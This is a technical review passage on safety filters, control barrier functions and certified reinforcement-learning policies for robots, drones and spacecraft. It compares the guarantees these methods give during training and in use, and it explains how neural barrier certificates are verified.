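One remedy is to use V as a barrier function, which is valid wherever V is smooth. The filter then has the largest safe set and still slows the car gradually. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* that the two methods combine easily because, for control-affine systems, both impose one linear constraint on the action in each state. The barrier version adds the term α(h) to that constraint.

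Lavanakul and colleagues also construct a constraint from any invariant set. It permits an action only if the system would still be inside the set after holding that action for a fixed time, the look-ahead. For the car at 2 metres per second, a look-ahead of 0.1 seconds restricts the proposed acceleration only within 1.4 metres of the wall, while a look-ahead of one second restricts it from 5.8 metres. If the look-ahead is too long, there may be no permitted action.

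*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a second constraint to a barrier filter to reduce later corrections. The constraint is based on a learned estimate of how much the filter will have to intervene in the future. The filter may relax this constraint but never the barrier condition, so an error in the estimate can make the machine less efficient but not unsafe.

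Hsu and colleagues recommend a similar division for fallback policies. Reinforcement learning trains the fallback, often against a second network that learns to produce the worst disturbances, but the filter treats the fallback as untrusted. Before accepting an action, the filter calculates every state the system could reach under the fallback and checks that none is a failure and that the system always ends in a known safe set. A badly trained fallback causes more interventions but does not weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the check.

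## Certifying the policy and running it without a filter

The filters described so far run for as long as the machine does. Some researchers would rather build safety into the policy, so that the finished machine runs a single network with no filter to override it. One reason is that a filter needs extra components. In *HULK*, Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026) list those that a barrier filter adds to a learned policy: a simplified model of the robot, the barrier's gradient and a solver. Computing time is rarely the obstacle, since a computer can solve a barrier filter's small quadratic program hundreds of times a second.

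Late corrections are a more serious objection. A policy that doesn't know about the filter keeps heading toward unsafe states until the filter intervenes. Chen and colleagues warn that, besides creating the unwanted resting points described earlier, a filter can make a system cycle endlessly or drift away without limit. In tests reported in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a barrier filter protecting a person near a robot often pushed the robot into states from which its policy had difficulty recovering. The robot completed its task 43% of the time with that filter, but 80% with a filter that only slowed it down along its intended path. So the lower completion rate came from pushing the robot off its path rather than from filtering itself. Still, a policy that has learned to keep its distance can brake or turn early, so its motion should be smoother.

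Engineers can run a policy without a filter either by proving that particular policy is safe or by using a filter during training and then removing it.

### A certificate for one policy

The CBF condition requires that some allowed action keep h from falling too fast. To certify a fixed policy π, engineers put the policy's own action into the inequality:

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)π(x)) ≥ −α(h(x))

If this holds throughout the safe set, the policy keeps the system inside it. Dawson and colleagues call such an h a barrier function for the closed loop, meaning the system and its policy together, whereas a CBF describes the system alone.

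Suppose the braking car can slow down by 2 metres per second squared, but its policy always brakes at 1.5. With h = x − v²/3, this policy keeps h constant until the car stops, so the condition holds and the policy is safe from every state with h ≥ 0. Now suppose retraining makes the policy brake at 1.4 instead. Starting 1.35 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, a state the old proof covered, the car needs 1.43 metres to stop, so it crashes. The function h is still a valid CBF because the car could brake harder, and a filter would make it do so.

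A closed-loop proof therefore covers the policy that the machine actually runs, but it no longer applies once someone retrains that policy. It must also account for every weight in the policy network. A CBF proof doesn't involve the policy, so it still holds after retraining, and the policy can be any size.

### Training the policy and certificate together

A policy trained only for reward may be impossible to certify. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, say that engineers often fail to find a certificate even after many rounds of training and checking. Their method uses each failed search to guide the next change to the policy.

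At every training step, their algorithm looks for a certificate and measures the smallest amount c by which it would have to loosen the conditions for one to exist. If c is zero, the certificate is valid and training stops. Otherwise, the algorithm calculates how c depends on the policy's parameters and adjusts them to raise

expected return − λc²

while gradually increasing λ. The policy thus moves towards behaviour that is easier to certify without ignoring the task. A shield halts any training episode that might become unsafe at the next step, but the finished policy runs without it.

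The method found a certificate in all four test problems, which had between two and six state variables. Two were safety problems that required a barrier function, including one about keeping a car in its lane. The comparison method penalised danger or instability and searched for a certificate at each iteration. It found only one, a Lyapunov function for the lane-keeping car, and its policy entered the unsafe region in the other safety problem.

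These policies were simple formulas with a few adjustable coefficients, not neural networks. The certificates were polynomials, so the algorithm could prove the conditions algebraically. Wang and colleagues also estimated some of the system's coefficients during training, and the proof holds only for the estimated values. In the experiments the estimates always converged to the true values, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

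### A spacecraft that docks

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) certifies a neural policy that steers a 12-kilogram spacecraft towards another in two dimensions. The spacecraft must dock without exceeding a speed limit of about 0.2 metres per second, which rises slightly with the distance between them.

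Ordinary reinforcement learning was unreliable on this task. All but the smallest networks docked in nearly every one of 4,000 simulated trips, but they did not obey the speed limit consistently, and larger networks were not always safer. A policy with two hidden layers of 32 neurons obeyed the limit on 5% of trips, one with layers of 64 on 100%, and one with layers of 200 on 92%.

The certificate is a second network, V, which must satisfy three conditions for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

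- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the docking area with V ≤ β, the policy's action lowers V by at least ε.

V starts at or below β and falls at every step, so the spacecraft can't reach an unsafe state, where V would be above β. V also has a lower limit, so it can't fall for ever, and the spacecraft must eventually dock. A barrier function alone would not prove that the spacecraft docks, since a spacecraft that never moved would also be safe.

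Mandal and colleagues first trained a policy by reinforcement learning, then trained the policy and V together until neither broke the conditions at any sampled state. A verifier, a program that either proves the conditions everywhere or returns a counterexample, then checked both networks. If it found a counterexample, they added nearby states to the training data and repeated the process. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), a companion paper, describes training V alone for a few iterations before the joint training, because a random V would disrupt the policy. It also reports that several reachability methods failed on the docking task.

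The verifier could only handle tiny networks, so the policy had two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate had two layers of 30. The basic method almost never succeeded within its 12-hour limit. Fixing V in advance in the docking area and the unsafe region made the problem easier. All five attempts then succeeded for starting positions up to 2 metres from the target along each axis, but none did at 4 metres.

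To cover starting positions farther away, Mandal and colleagues chained several policies together. Each outer policy brings the spacecraft into the region certified for the next policy, which then takes over. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 metres away and took about 5.7 hours to produce, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. This is a proof for a neural policy, but the system has only four state variables and its equations are close to linear.

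The proof also allows very slow docking. With the study's value of ε, V could take ten million steps to fall by one unit. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) addresses this weakness with controllers found by automated search. Its certificate shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step, which gives a definite deadline. For instance, if V falls by 1% per step and has to shrink to a ten-thousandth of its starting value, the spacecraft docks within 917 steps. The method recomputes the deadline in exact arithmetic to exclude rounding errors. However, its docking model puts no limit on thrust, so its problem is easier than the one Mandal and colleagues solved. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends certificates of this type to several connected systems.

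### Removing the filter after training

Nobody has come close to verifying a humanoid robot's policy in this way. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) instead try to train the policy to be safe, without proving that the finished policy is safe. They use a barrier filter and an extra reward during training and remove both afterwards.

The filter works on a simplified model in which the policy directly chooses the velocity v of a position q. It leaves a proposed velocity unchanged if ∇h·v ≥ −αh, where α is now a positive number. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that satisfies this inequality, using the closed formula given earlier for a single barrier. The formula needs no solver, so the filter can run in thousands of simulated robots at once.

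The formula comes from continuous time, but a simulator moves in steps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that, under the filter, h after k steps satisfies

h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(q₀) − μ/(αΔt)

The first term is the usual gradual decay towards zero. The second is an error that occurs because h can curve within a step, and it goes to zero as Δt does. For example, the error is at most 2.5 millimetres if h curves like a circle one metre in radius, the robot moves at 1 metre per second, α is 1 and Δt is 0.005 seconds.

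This theorem covers only filtered motion in the simplified model, not the policy running without the filter. It also assumes a smooth h, but the h in the paper's navigation test is the smallest of several distances and has kinks where two obstacles are equally near.

The extra reward is meant to fill that gap. It scores the velocity that the policy proposed, even though the robot executes the corrected one:

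min(∇h·v_policy + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v_policy − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

The first term penalises the proposal by the amount it breaks the barrier condition. The other terms add a penalty of up to 1 that grows with the size of the correction. In the earlier example, a robot half a metre from a wall proposed to drive at it at 2 metres per second, and the filter cut this to 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The navigation test multiplies this by 100, so the robot loses 250 points. A step's progress towards the goal earns at most 20, so the penalty strongly discourages relying on the filter.

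### What each part contributes

In the navigation test, a robot had to cross a flat area with randomly placed obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained it with the filter, the reward, both or neither, and measured how often it reached the goal in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
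| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the robot trained with the filter alone did worse than a robot trained with no protection. Its training had never penalized unsafe proposals, so it did little to discourage them. The barrier reward prevents this and accounts for nearly all the success of the unfiltered policy. Also training with the filter raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

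The training filter was more useful for preventing violations during training and speeding up learning. It also seems to have helped when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. In that case, success without a filter was 91.7% after training with both the filter and the reward, and 87.6% after training with the reward alone.

Removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so the policy had learned most but not all of what the filter did. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as safe deployment without a runtime filter.

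### Obstacles and stairs

The same method trained a policy in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and the policy was then transferred directly to the real robot. For obstacle avoidance, h was the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle. A camera located the obstacle, and the software treated it as a cylinder. When the operator commanded the robot to walk into the obstacles, it changed its velocity to avoid them.

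For stairs, h was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step, so the reward discouraged the robot from hitting the step with its foot. The robot could not see the stairs and had to judge them from its joints and movements. It climbed wooden steps 14 centimetres high and outdoor concrete steps of similar height. On steps 30 centimetres high, a policy trained without the barrier method caught its feet and stumbled, while the CBF-RL policy went up and down. The stair reward also included terms for lifting the feet and landing gently, so the barrier may not be the only reason for the difference.

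These trials show that the policy can transfer to a real robot, but Yang and colleagues give no failure rate. They have a good practical reason for leaving out the filter, which will intervene on the wrong actions if the robot misjudges its position. A policy trained on noisy measurements can learn to allow for the noise.

Dang and colleagues, including CBF-RL co-author Aaron Ames, later used the method to train a G1 to carry heavy loads. Their barrier is based on the capture point, where the robot would have to place its support to stop. In simulation with 10 kilograms on each arm, adding the barrier cut the error in sideways speed from 0.257 to 0.142 metres per second. The robot also withstood pushes of 130 newtons instead of 110. But it followed commands less accurately when forces pulled on its wrists as it walked. Dang and colleagues state that the barrier gives no safety guarantee once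 the policy runs without a filter.

### The case for keeping the filter

Engineers who keep the filter worry most about rare states, because a policy that has learned to be safe but has no proof of safety may never have encountered them in training. The training filter could add to the problem by keeping the robot away from dangerous states, which gives the policy less practice at recovering from them. A filter with a valid certificate doesn't depend on such practice, since it calculates safe actions from the equations of motion. A closed-loop proof also covers every state in its region, including rare ones, provided the model is right.

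*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) identifies unfamiliar states as a cause of failure on real robots. On an H1 humanoid, a policy trained with a safe reinforcement learning method still violated its constraints 10 times a second. A runtime filter reduced this to 0.8 times a second, although in theory there should be no violations.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested safety filters on driving policies known to be unsafe. Filters that always kept a backup manoeuvre available prevented every collision, even on a map the policies had never seen, but some collisions still happened with filters that checked only one step ahead. Traffic also flowed faster with the backup filters, because fewer cars crashed before reaching their exits.

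Paredes and Hereid (2026), in *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction*, compared a filter, a barrier reward and a combination of the two on Digit, a simulated humanoid. The robot had to keep its feet at least 8 centimetres apart while strong pushes hit it every three seconds. Paredes and Hereid added up how far the robot's steps fell short of that limit and scaled the totals so that the unprotected policy's was 1. The filter alone reduced the total to 0.23, the barrier reward alone to 0.13, and the two together to zero.

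The reward did better than the filter here because the filter corrected the planned footstep, and the robot did not always step exactly where planned. Using both also made the robot's sideways speed vary over a wider range, which supports the complaint that filters make motion less smooth. Each figure comes from a single trial. Paredes and Hereid conclude that a reward alone cannot guarantee safety.

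Other papers agree that a policy should learn about safety but keep the filter afterwards. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) adapts a finished policy to a filter already on the robot. *BarrierFormer* (2026) left the filter on when it reimplemented CBF-RL for a comparison.

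A filter also makes safety constraints easier to change. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) argues that a safety layer should work with any policy and accept constraints that the user sets at deployment. If a customer wants a robot to keep its hands away from a new machine, a filter needs a new h for that machine, while a policy with safety trained into it may need more training in simulation.

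## What each arrangement guarantees in training and in use

Researchers call all of these arrangements safe, but they use the word in different senses. A policy may count as safe because it crashes less often than it used to, because its average number of crashes stays below a set limit, or because it cannot crash as long as the brakes work as specified. Some claims cover only the trained policy, while others also cover every step of training.

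### Five kinds of guarantee

From weak to strong, a claim of safety can be:

- A tendency: training makes failures rarer, but nobody states a limit.
- A bound on expected cost: the total cost of an episode, averaged over all episodes, is at most d.
- A bound on the probability of failure: the chance that an episode contains any failure is at most δ.
- Failure with probability zero: for random disturbances of a known kind, the chance that the system ever enters the failure set is exactly zero.
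- Safety against every disturbance within a stated bound: the system stays out of the failure set even if an opponent chooses the disturbances.

A bound on expected cost sometimes implies a bound on probability. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the inequality

P(any unsafe step in the episode) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

which holds because an episode with a failure has at least one unsafe step. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore limits failures to 1% of episodes. But a budget of one step or more doesn't limit the probability at all. Suppose one policy fails on 1% of trips and then spends 200 steps in the failure set, while another spends two steps there on every trip. Both average two unsafe steps per trip.

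Discounting weakens the link further, because a discounted budget hardly counts late failures. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a budget designed to keep the failure probability below δ over an episode of n steps. They prove that with discounting it guarantees only δ multiplied by

κ = (1 − γⁿ) / (n(1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹)

Episodes in the humanoid tests last 500 steps. At that length, κ is about 30 when γ = 0.99, so a target of 1% becomes a guarantee of about 30%. When γ = 0.999, the same target becomes a guarantee of about 1.3%.

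*Saute RL* (2022) instead requires the total cost to stay within the budget with probability one, meaning on essentially every run. The policy receives the remaining budget as an input, and in the ideal version of the problem, exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty. The theorem covers only the optimal policy for that ideal problem, whereas actual training uses a large finite penalty. In the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, a version of this method usually finished training over its limit.

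For random disturbances of limited size, the two strongest guarantees require much the same actions. Oh and colleagues, who require a safety violation to have probability zero, call an action safe only if every next state it could lead to is in the control-invariant set. If the disturbances have no limit, neither guarantee is usually possible. For example, if gusts of wind follow a normal distribution, gusts of any strength are possible, and a drone that flies around a room for long enough will be blown into a wall. The designer therefore has to assume a maximum gust strength.

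*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts guarantees into three levels. Level I encourages safety and includes both penalties and limits on expected cost. At Level II, the system satisfies each constraint with at least a chosen probability. At Level III, it always satisfies every constraint. Level III includes both guarantees that failure has probability zero and guarantees of safety against every bounded disturbance.

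The levels are useful but obscure some large differences between guarantees. A limit on expected cost counts as Level I even when it amounts to a bound on the probability of a crash. Level II requires constraints to hold with a given probability at each step, so it can permit frequent failures over a whole episode.

### A million episodes

If a fleet of delivery robots makes a million trips, each ending at the first failure, a budget of 0.01 failures per trip permits 10,000 failures, while a valid filter permits none.

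However, a filter's guarantee holds only if its model is right. If the model's assumptions hold with probability 1 − δ, so does the guarantee. With δ at 1%, there is a 99% chance that the fleet will have no failures and a 1% chance that the guarantee doesn't apply. All million trips could fail in the second case, so the overall expected number of failures could be as high as 10,000, the same as under the budget.

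The two risks still differ in how failures are spread across trips. Under the budget, the company should expect up to one failure per hundred trips. With the filter, it will probably see none, but if an assumption is wrong, every robot that shares the filter is exposed to the same error. For instance, if the filter underestimates stopping distances on ice, robots across the fleet could crash in the same cold week. If the assumption instead has a separate 1% chance of failing on each trip, the filter's guarantee is no better than the budget's.

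Tests alone can't easily establish a very low failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one trip in a million fails would take about three million trips without a failure. A proof can cover rare cases that never came up in testing, but only if its assumptions hold.

### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Guarantee in training | Guarantee in use | What the designer must know beforehand | What voids the guarantee |
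|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | None | A tendency | How to detect a failure and how heavily to penalise it | There is no stated limit to void |
| CMDP | Usually none; some methods limit the excess cost | Expected cost within budget, if training found such a policy | A cost and a budget | Poor convergence, estimation errors, or conditions unlike those in training |
| Certified policy without a filter | None from the final certificate | No failures from any state the proof covers | Equations of motion and a bound on their error | Retraining, a start outside the proven region, or a larger model error |
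| Unverified learned filter | A tendency, often a strong one | A tendency, often a strong one | A simulator or data, and a measure of danger | There is no proof to void; one wrong estimate can let a failure through |
| Verified filter | No failures, even with an untrained policy | No failures while the filter runs | Equations of motion, a bound on disturbances and a valid certificate | An unsafe start, a larger disturbance, or a change in the machine |

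The entry for a verified filter assumes that the guarantee covers every bounded disturbance. If the filter relies on a statistical model, as in the work of Cheng and colleagues, the guarantee holds only with some probability.

For constrained methods, the guarantee in training is usually the weak point. CPO's theorem limits the excess cost after each update, but only loosely. Mestres and colleagues try to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. Let V₁ be the amount by which the policy's expected cost, or its failure probability, exceeds the permitted level. Their algorithm picks the change ξ to the policy's parameters that comes closest to the direction of fastest improvement on the task, subject to

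αV₁ + ∇V₁·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

where α and β are positive numbers. If h = −V₁, this is the barrier condition with an extra margin, applied to the policy's parameters instead of the machine's state. If the first policy is within the limit, all later ones exceed it by at most a small amount, with high probability. That amount depends on the bias of the estimates and on the number of episodes used for each update.

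For 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, the theorem requires about 490 million episodes per update if the policy has 100,000 parameters, the gradient estimate for each parameter lies between −1 and 1, and the permitted sampling error is 0.1. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't use as many episodes as the theorem requires, and that they have no tight bounds on the bias.

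The method works better in practice than one would expect from the theorem. When a simulated humanoid had to squat without lowering its base below 0.4 metres, the method violated the limit less often than CPO or a Lagrangian method. A fixed penalty did about as well, but only with the right weight, which varied from task to task. Even if the theorem's conditions held, the limit would apply to each policy's average, so some crashes could still occur during training.

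An experiment by Oh and colleagues showed the difference between a valid filter and an unverified one. A simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall in the other. Both filters used a learned fallback policy. The unverified filter relied on a neural network's estimate of the safety value function. The valid filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car then reached a safe stop.

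The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The filter that relied on the value network allowed some, though fewer than CPO or a standard algorithm that ended the episode at each violation. Neither filter had a verified fallback, but if a simulation of the fallback ends in a safe stop, the fallback works from the state where the simulation began, provided the simulation is accurate.

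An unverified filter can still score perfectly in tests. *FAITH* (2026) reports a measured safety rate of 100% for a policy trained with a fixed learned filter. But cutting the maximum training penalty to a quarter of its value reduced safety. Safety also fell slightly when the policy did not train on the filtered system, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which made it harder to learn a good filter. With a valid filter, safety would not depend on the policy in this way.

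### Filtering in training, in use or in both

A filter protects the machine only while the filter is running, so a policy that uses one only in training has no safety guarantee afterward. Wang recorded no collisions in training with a verified filter but warns that the learned policy is not guaranteed to be safe without it. In the navigation test by Yang and colleagues, a policy trained with a filter and no safety reward reached the goal far less often when the filter was removed.

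If the filter runs only in use, the full guarantee covers the finished machine but not its training. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. If training takes place on a real machine, the filter has to run in both phases.

The filter can be part of the training environment or the last layer of the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares these two designs. The choice affects how the policy learns but not the safety guarantee, because in both designs only the corrected action reaches the machine.

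In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared the phases directly. They used PPO to train a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone with four rotors, to follow a figure-eight path in five seconds. A predictive filter checked 20 steps ahead. The limits on the drone's position were 5% tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break them.

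They changed training in three ways. The filter corrected the policy's actions, the reward penalized the squared size of each correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The last change matters because a random starting state can be within the limits even when no sequence of actions would keep the system within them.

The reward measured how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum total of 250. With the filter on in flight, a policy trained without these changes scored 200.2 on average, and one trained with all three scored 214.1. Without the filter, the second policy scored 31.2. A correction penalty ten times as large raised the unfiltered score to 210.7, but the results varied widely and the drone still broke its limits.

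Filtering in both training and use had only a modest advantage over filtering only in use. Adding an ordinary penalty for violations to the unfiltered training raised the score in filtered flight to 210.3, less than four points below the best result. Scores in both groups had a standard deviation of about 14. The three changes also made each training step about five times slower, although the policy needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a score of 200.

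The effect on safety during training was much clearer. The drone broke a limit in 82.8% of training steps without the changes and in 0.22% with them. The remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the limits on the state, so the filter could accept a violation, with a penalty, when it found no plan within them. In the final simulated flights, the filtered policies had no violations, however they had been trained. Every kind of policy broke the limits when it flew without the filter.

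Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained policies in a more detailed simulation and flew each version five times on a real Crazyflie. The drone had to fly a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, and the maximum score was 375. With the filter on, the policy that had trained without a filter or a violation penalty scored 263.5, and the one that had trained with the filter scored 316.1. A policy that had trained with only a large violation penalty scored 311.7, so again most of the improvement was possible without filtering in training.

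The real flights did not have the strict guarantee, because the filter's bound on model error was smaller than some of the errors already measured. The largest measured error was 0.127, but the bound was set at 0.052, the mean error plus three standard deviations, because there were many outliers. The study reports how well and how smoothly the real drone flew, but not how often it broke its limits.

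### What no safety guarantee covers

None of these guarantees means the machine will finish its task, since a robot that never leaves its charging station can satisfy all of them. Proving that it will finish requires an additional condition, like the one Mandal and colleagues used for docking.

The guarantees also depend on the designer specifying the failure set correctly. Brunke and colleagues note that the true constraints, like the true equations of motion, may be partly unknown. For instance, in the simulator of Sisask and colleagues, a filter that defined running a red light as crossing the stop line would have let cars run the light by swerving around the line.

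Mestres and colleagues defined safe walking for their humanoid by the height of its base, how far it leaned and whether its centre of pressure stayed within its footprint. These conditions don't cover collisions, so a robot that walks into a person without losing its balance still meets them.

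## Whether a neural certificate can be proved correct

A verified filter's guarantee depends on its certificate. If the certificate is a neural CBF, a neural network h trained to serve as a control barrier function, the guarantee requires a proof that the barrier condition holds in every state, not only in those used for training.

### What training checks

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network breaks the conditions at sampled states. Wang and colleagues at Delft use a loss with two parts. At a sampled state outside the failure set, it is

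| min { ρ(x) − h(x), max over u of h' + γh(x) − λ } |

and at a sampled failure state it is

max { h(x) + λ, 0 }

Here ρ(x) is the distance to the nearest failure state, γh is the α(h) term in the barrier condition, and λ is a small margin, set to 0.05. The second part pushes h below zero in the failure set. The first part is zero only if h is at most ρ, the barrier condition holds with margin λ, and at least one of these two constraints holds with equality. This condition is a version of the reachability equation, whose solution gives the largest safe set, so the first part discourages the network from learning a needlessly small one.

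*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler loss terms. One pushes h up in sampled states outside the failure set, another pushes it down in failure states, with extra weight on the worst of them, and a third penalises violations of the barrier condition. The penalty conflicts with the upward push in states where failure has not yet happened but can no longer be avoided, such as when a car is too close to a wall to stop. Training therefore begins without the penalty and phases it in once the network can tell failure states from the rest.

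Either loss can fall to zero while the condition fails between the samples, and the Delft team warns that it could fail almost everywhere. Adding samples helps less as the number of state variables grows. A million evenly spaced samples put 1,000 along each axis for a system with two state variables and about 32 for one with four. A drone has 12 state variables, which leaves only about three samples along each axis.

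Checking the condition at one sample proves it for nearby states only if there is a limit on how fast the network's output and gradient change. Suppose the condition holds with a margin of 0.05 at every sample, and the expression being checked can change by at most 20 per unit of distance. Each sample then covers a radius of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The Delft team's pendulum has only two state variables, but covering its states would take more than three million samples. The team trained on 100,000, plus the counterexamples it found.

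### Bounding a network over a box

Instead of checking single states, many verifiers calculate a guaranteed range for every state in a box at once. The braking car gives a small example. Its brakes slow it by at most 2 metres per second squared, and suppose training has produced a network with two neurons:

h = x − ½ max(0, v) − ½ max(0, v − 1)

With α(h) = h, the verifier has to show that h' + h is at least zero under full braking. Since x' = −v and v' = −2, the rate h' is −v − 2s, where s is the slope of h with respect to v. At speeds below 1 metre per second, s is −½, and above that it is −1. For example, the verifier could check the condition on the box of states with x between 1 and 2 metres and v between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second.

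1. The neuron max(0, v) is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the neuron max(0, v − 1) is between 0 and 0.5.
2. So h is at least 1 − 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.
3. The slope s is between −1 and −½, so −2s is at least 1.
4. The term −v is at least −1.5, so h' is at least −1.5 + 1 = −0.5.
5. Therefore h' + h is at least −0.5.

A negative lower bound does not settle whether the condition holds throughout the box. The bound was too low because the calculation combined a speed of 1.5 with a slope that the network has only at speeds below 1. Splitting the box at v = 1 avoids this combination. In the slower half, h is at least 0.5 and h' is at least −1 + 1 = 0. In the faster half, h is at least 0 and h' is at least −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. In both halves h + h' is at least 0.5, so the two calculations cover all of the infinitely many states in the box.

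This method, interval arithmetic, gives loose bounds because it treats every quantity as independent. On this box, it would place v − v between −1 and 1. Linear bound propagation carries the bounds through the network as linear functions of the state, so such terms can cancel. These bounds are tighter, so the verifier needs fewer boxes.

If h' + h is strictly positive, this also ensures that the gradient of h is not zero on the border of the safe set, as required. Since h is zero on the border, a zero gradient would make h' + h zero there too. The Delft team instead argues that the gradient of its type of network will almost surely never be zero on the border.

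### Training against a verifier

The Delft team puts the verifier inside the training loop:

1. Train h for 20 epochs (passes through the training data).
2. Divide the state space into coarse boxes. In each one, bound h, its gradient and the equations of motion separately, then combine the bounds as in the car example.
3. Accept a box of failure states if the upper bound on h is below zero. Accept any other box if the lower bound on the barrier condition is above zero.
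4. Split the undecided boxes and test the pieces, until every box has passed or reached a minimum size.
5. If any box is still undecided, add its centre to the training data as a counterexample and return to step 1. Otherwise h is a control barrier function, and training stops.

The loop gives up after 100 rounds, and nothing guarantees that it will succeed before then.

A verifier is sound if every certificate it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts every valid certificate. The Delft verifier is meant to be sound but is not complete, because its bounds are pessimistic and it stops splitting boxes at a minimum size. An undecided box therefore doesn't prove a violation, and the condition may hold at some of the counterexamples. Incompleteness wastes time and may lead the verifier to reject a good certificate, but it is less dangerous than unsoundness, which can lead a verifier to approve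 a certificate that fails somewhere.

Some valid certificates fail verification however finely the verifier splits the boxes. The car's exact margin, x − v²/4, satisfies the barrier condition with equality all along the border of the safe set, so even a slightly pessimistic bound comes out negative there. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a related kind of certificate, a fine enough division will confirm any that satisfies its conditions strictly, with no equalities. To be verifiable, a certificate usually has to leave out a thin strip of the largest safe set. The Delft team's margin λ removes such a strip.

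### The Delft results

In 2023, researchers usually verified a neural certificate with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for a state that breaks the certificate's conditions and can prove that none exists. According to the Delft team, such solvers could handle only about 20 neurons in one or two hidden layers. The team's pendulum certificate had 36 neurons in one layer. It compared its loop with three other methods and tested each result on a grid of a million states.

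| Method | Why it stopped | Total time | Test points that broke the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft loop | Verified | 1,214 s | None |
| Training with an SMT solver | Reached the limit of 100 rounds | 5,312 s | 0.7742% |
| Neural certificate without verification | Loss converged | 585 s | 0.0013% |
| Reachability on a fine grid | Values converged | 104 s | 0.0064% |

The unverified network failed at only 13 of the million points. Sampling alone could easily have missed them, which is a good argument for verification. But the test grid also included states outside the certified set, where a violation doesn't let the system leave that set. The 13 points therefore don't show that a filter using this network would have failed.

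The grid method was more than ten times faster than the Delft loop and found a larger safe set, though without a proof. For a system this small, the neural network's clearest advantage was memory, since it needed 1.2 kilobytes while the grid needed about 24.

The proof may also have a gap, depending on how the verifier bounds the equations of motion over a box. The paper allows Taylor models, which can give guaranteed bounds, but it also allows sampling, which can miss the maximum between samples. For example, the pendulum's gravity term is 14.7 sin θ. Over a box from θ = 1.4 to θ = 1.8 radians, samples at the two ends give at most 14.5, but the term reaches 14.7 in between. The error shrinks quickly in smaller boxes, but a verifier that relies on sampling is still not sound. The paper doesn't specify which method it used for the pendulum.

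Wang and colleagues also trained a much larger certificate, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, for a robot crossing a room, a system with four state variables. They do not report that the verifier accepted it, so the robot's lack of collisions during training with the filter on is only a test result.

### Larger networks

Vertovec and colleagues removed much of the limit on network size. Their verifier uses linear bounds for both h and its gradient. It approximates the equations of motion with linear functions and adds a guaranteed bound on the error, so it doesn't need sampling. It divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits each undecided one along its longest edge. A graphics card processes many of these regions at once. The verifier can also use the bounds in the opposite direction to prove that a certificate is wrong.

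The team compared its verifier with dReal, an SMT solver, on identical networks. Three of the six test systems show the range of difficulty:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2, a standard test problem | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Darboux, a standard test problem | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
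| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not applicable |

The verifier was about 380 times faster than dReal on Barrier 2, and it ran on a consumer graphics card. However, Barrier 2 and Darboux have no control input. Their certificates show that a system stays safe on its own, so the verifier doesn't have to check that a suitable action exists.

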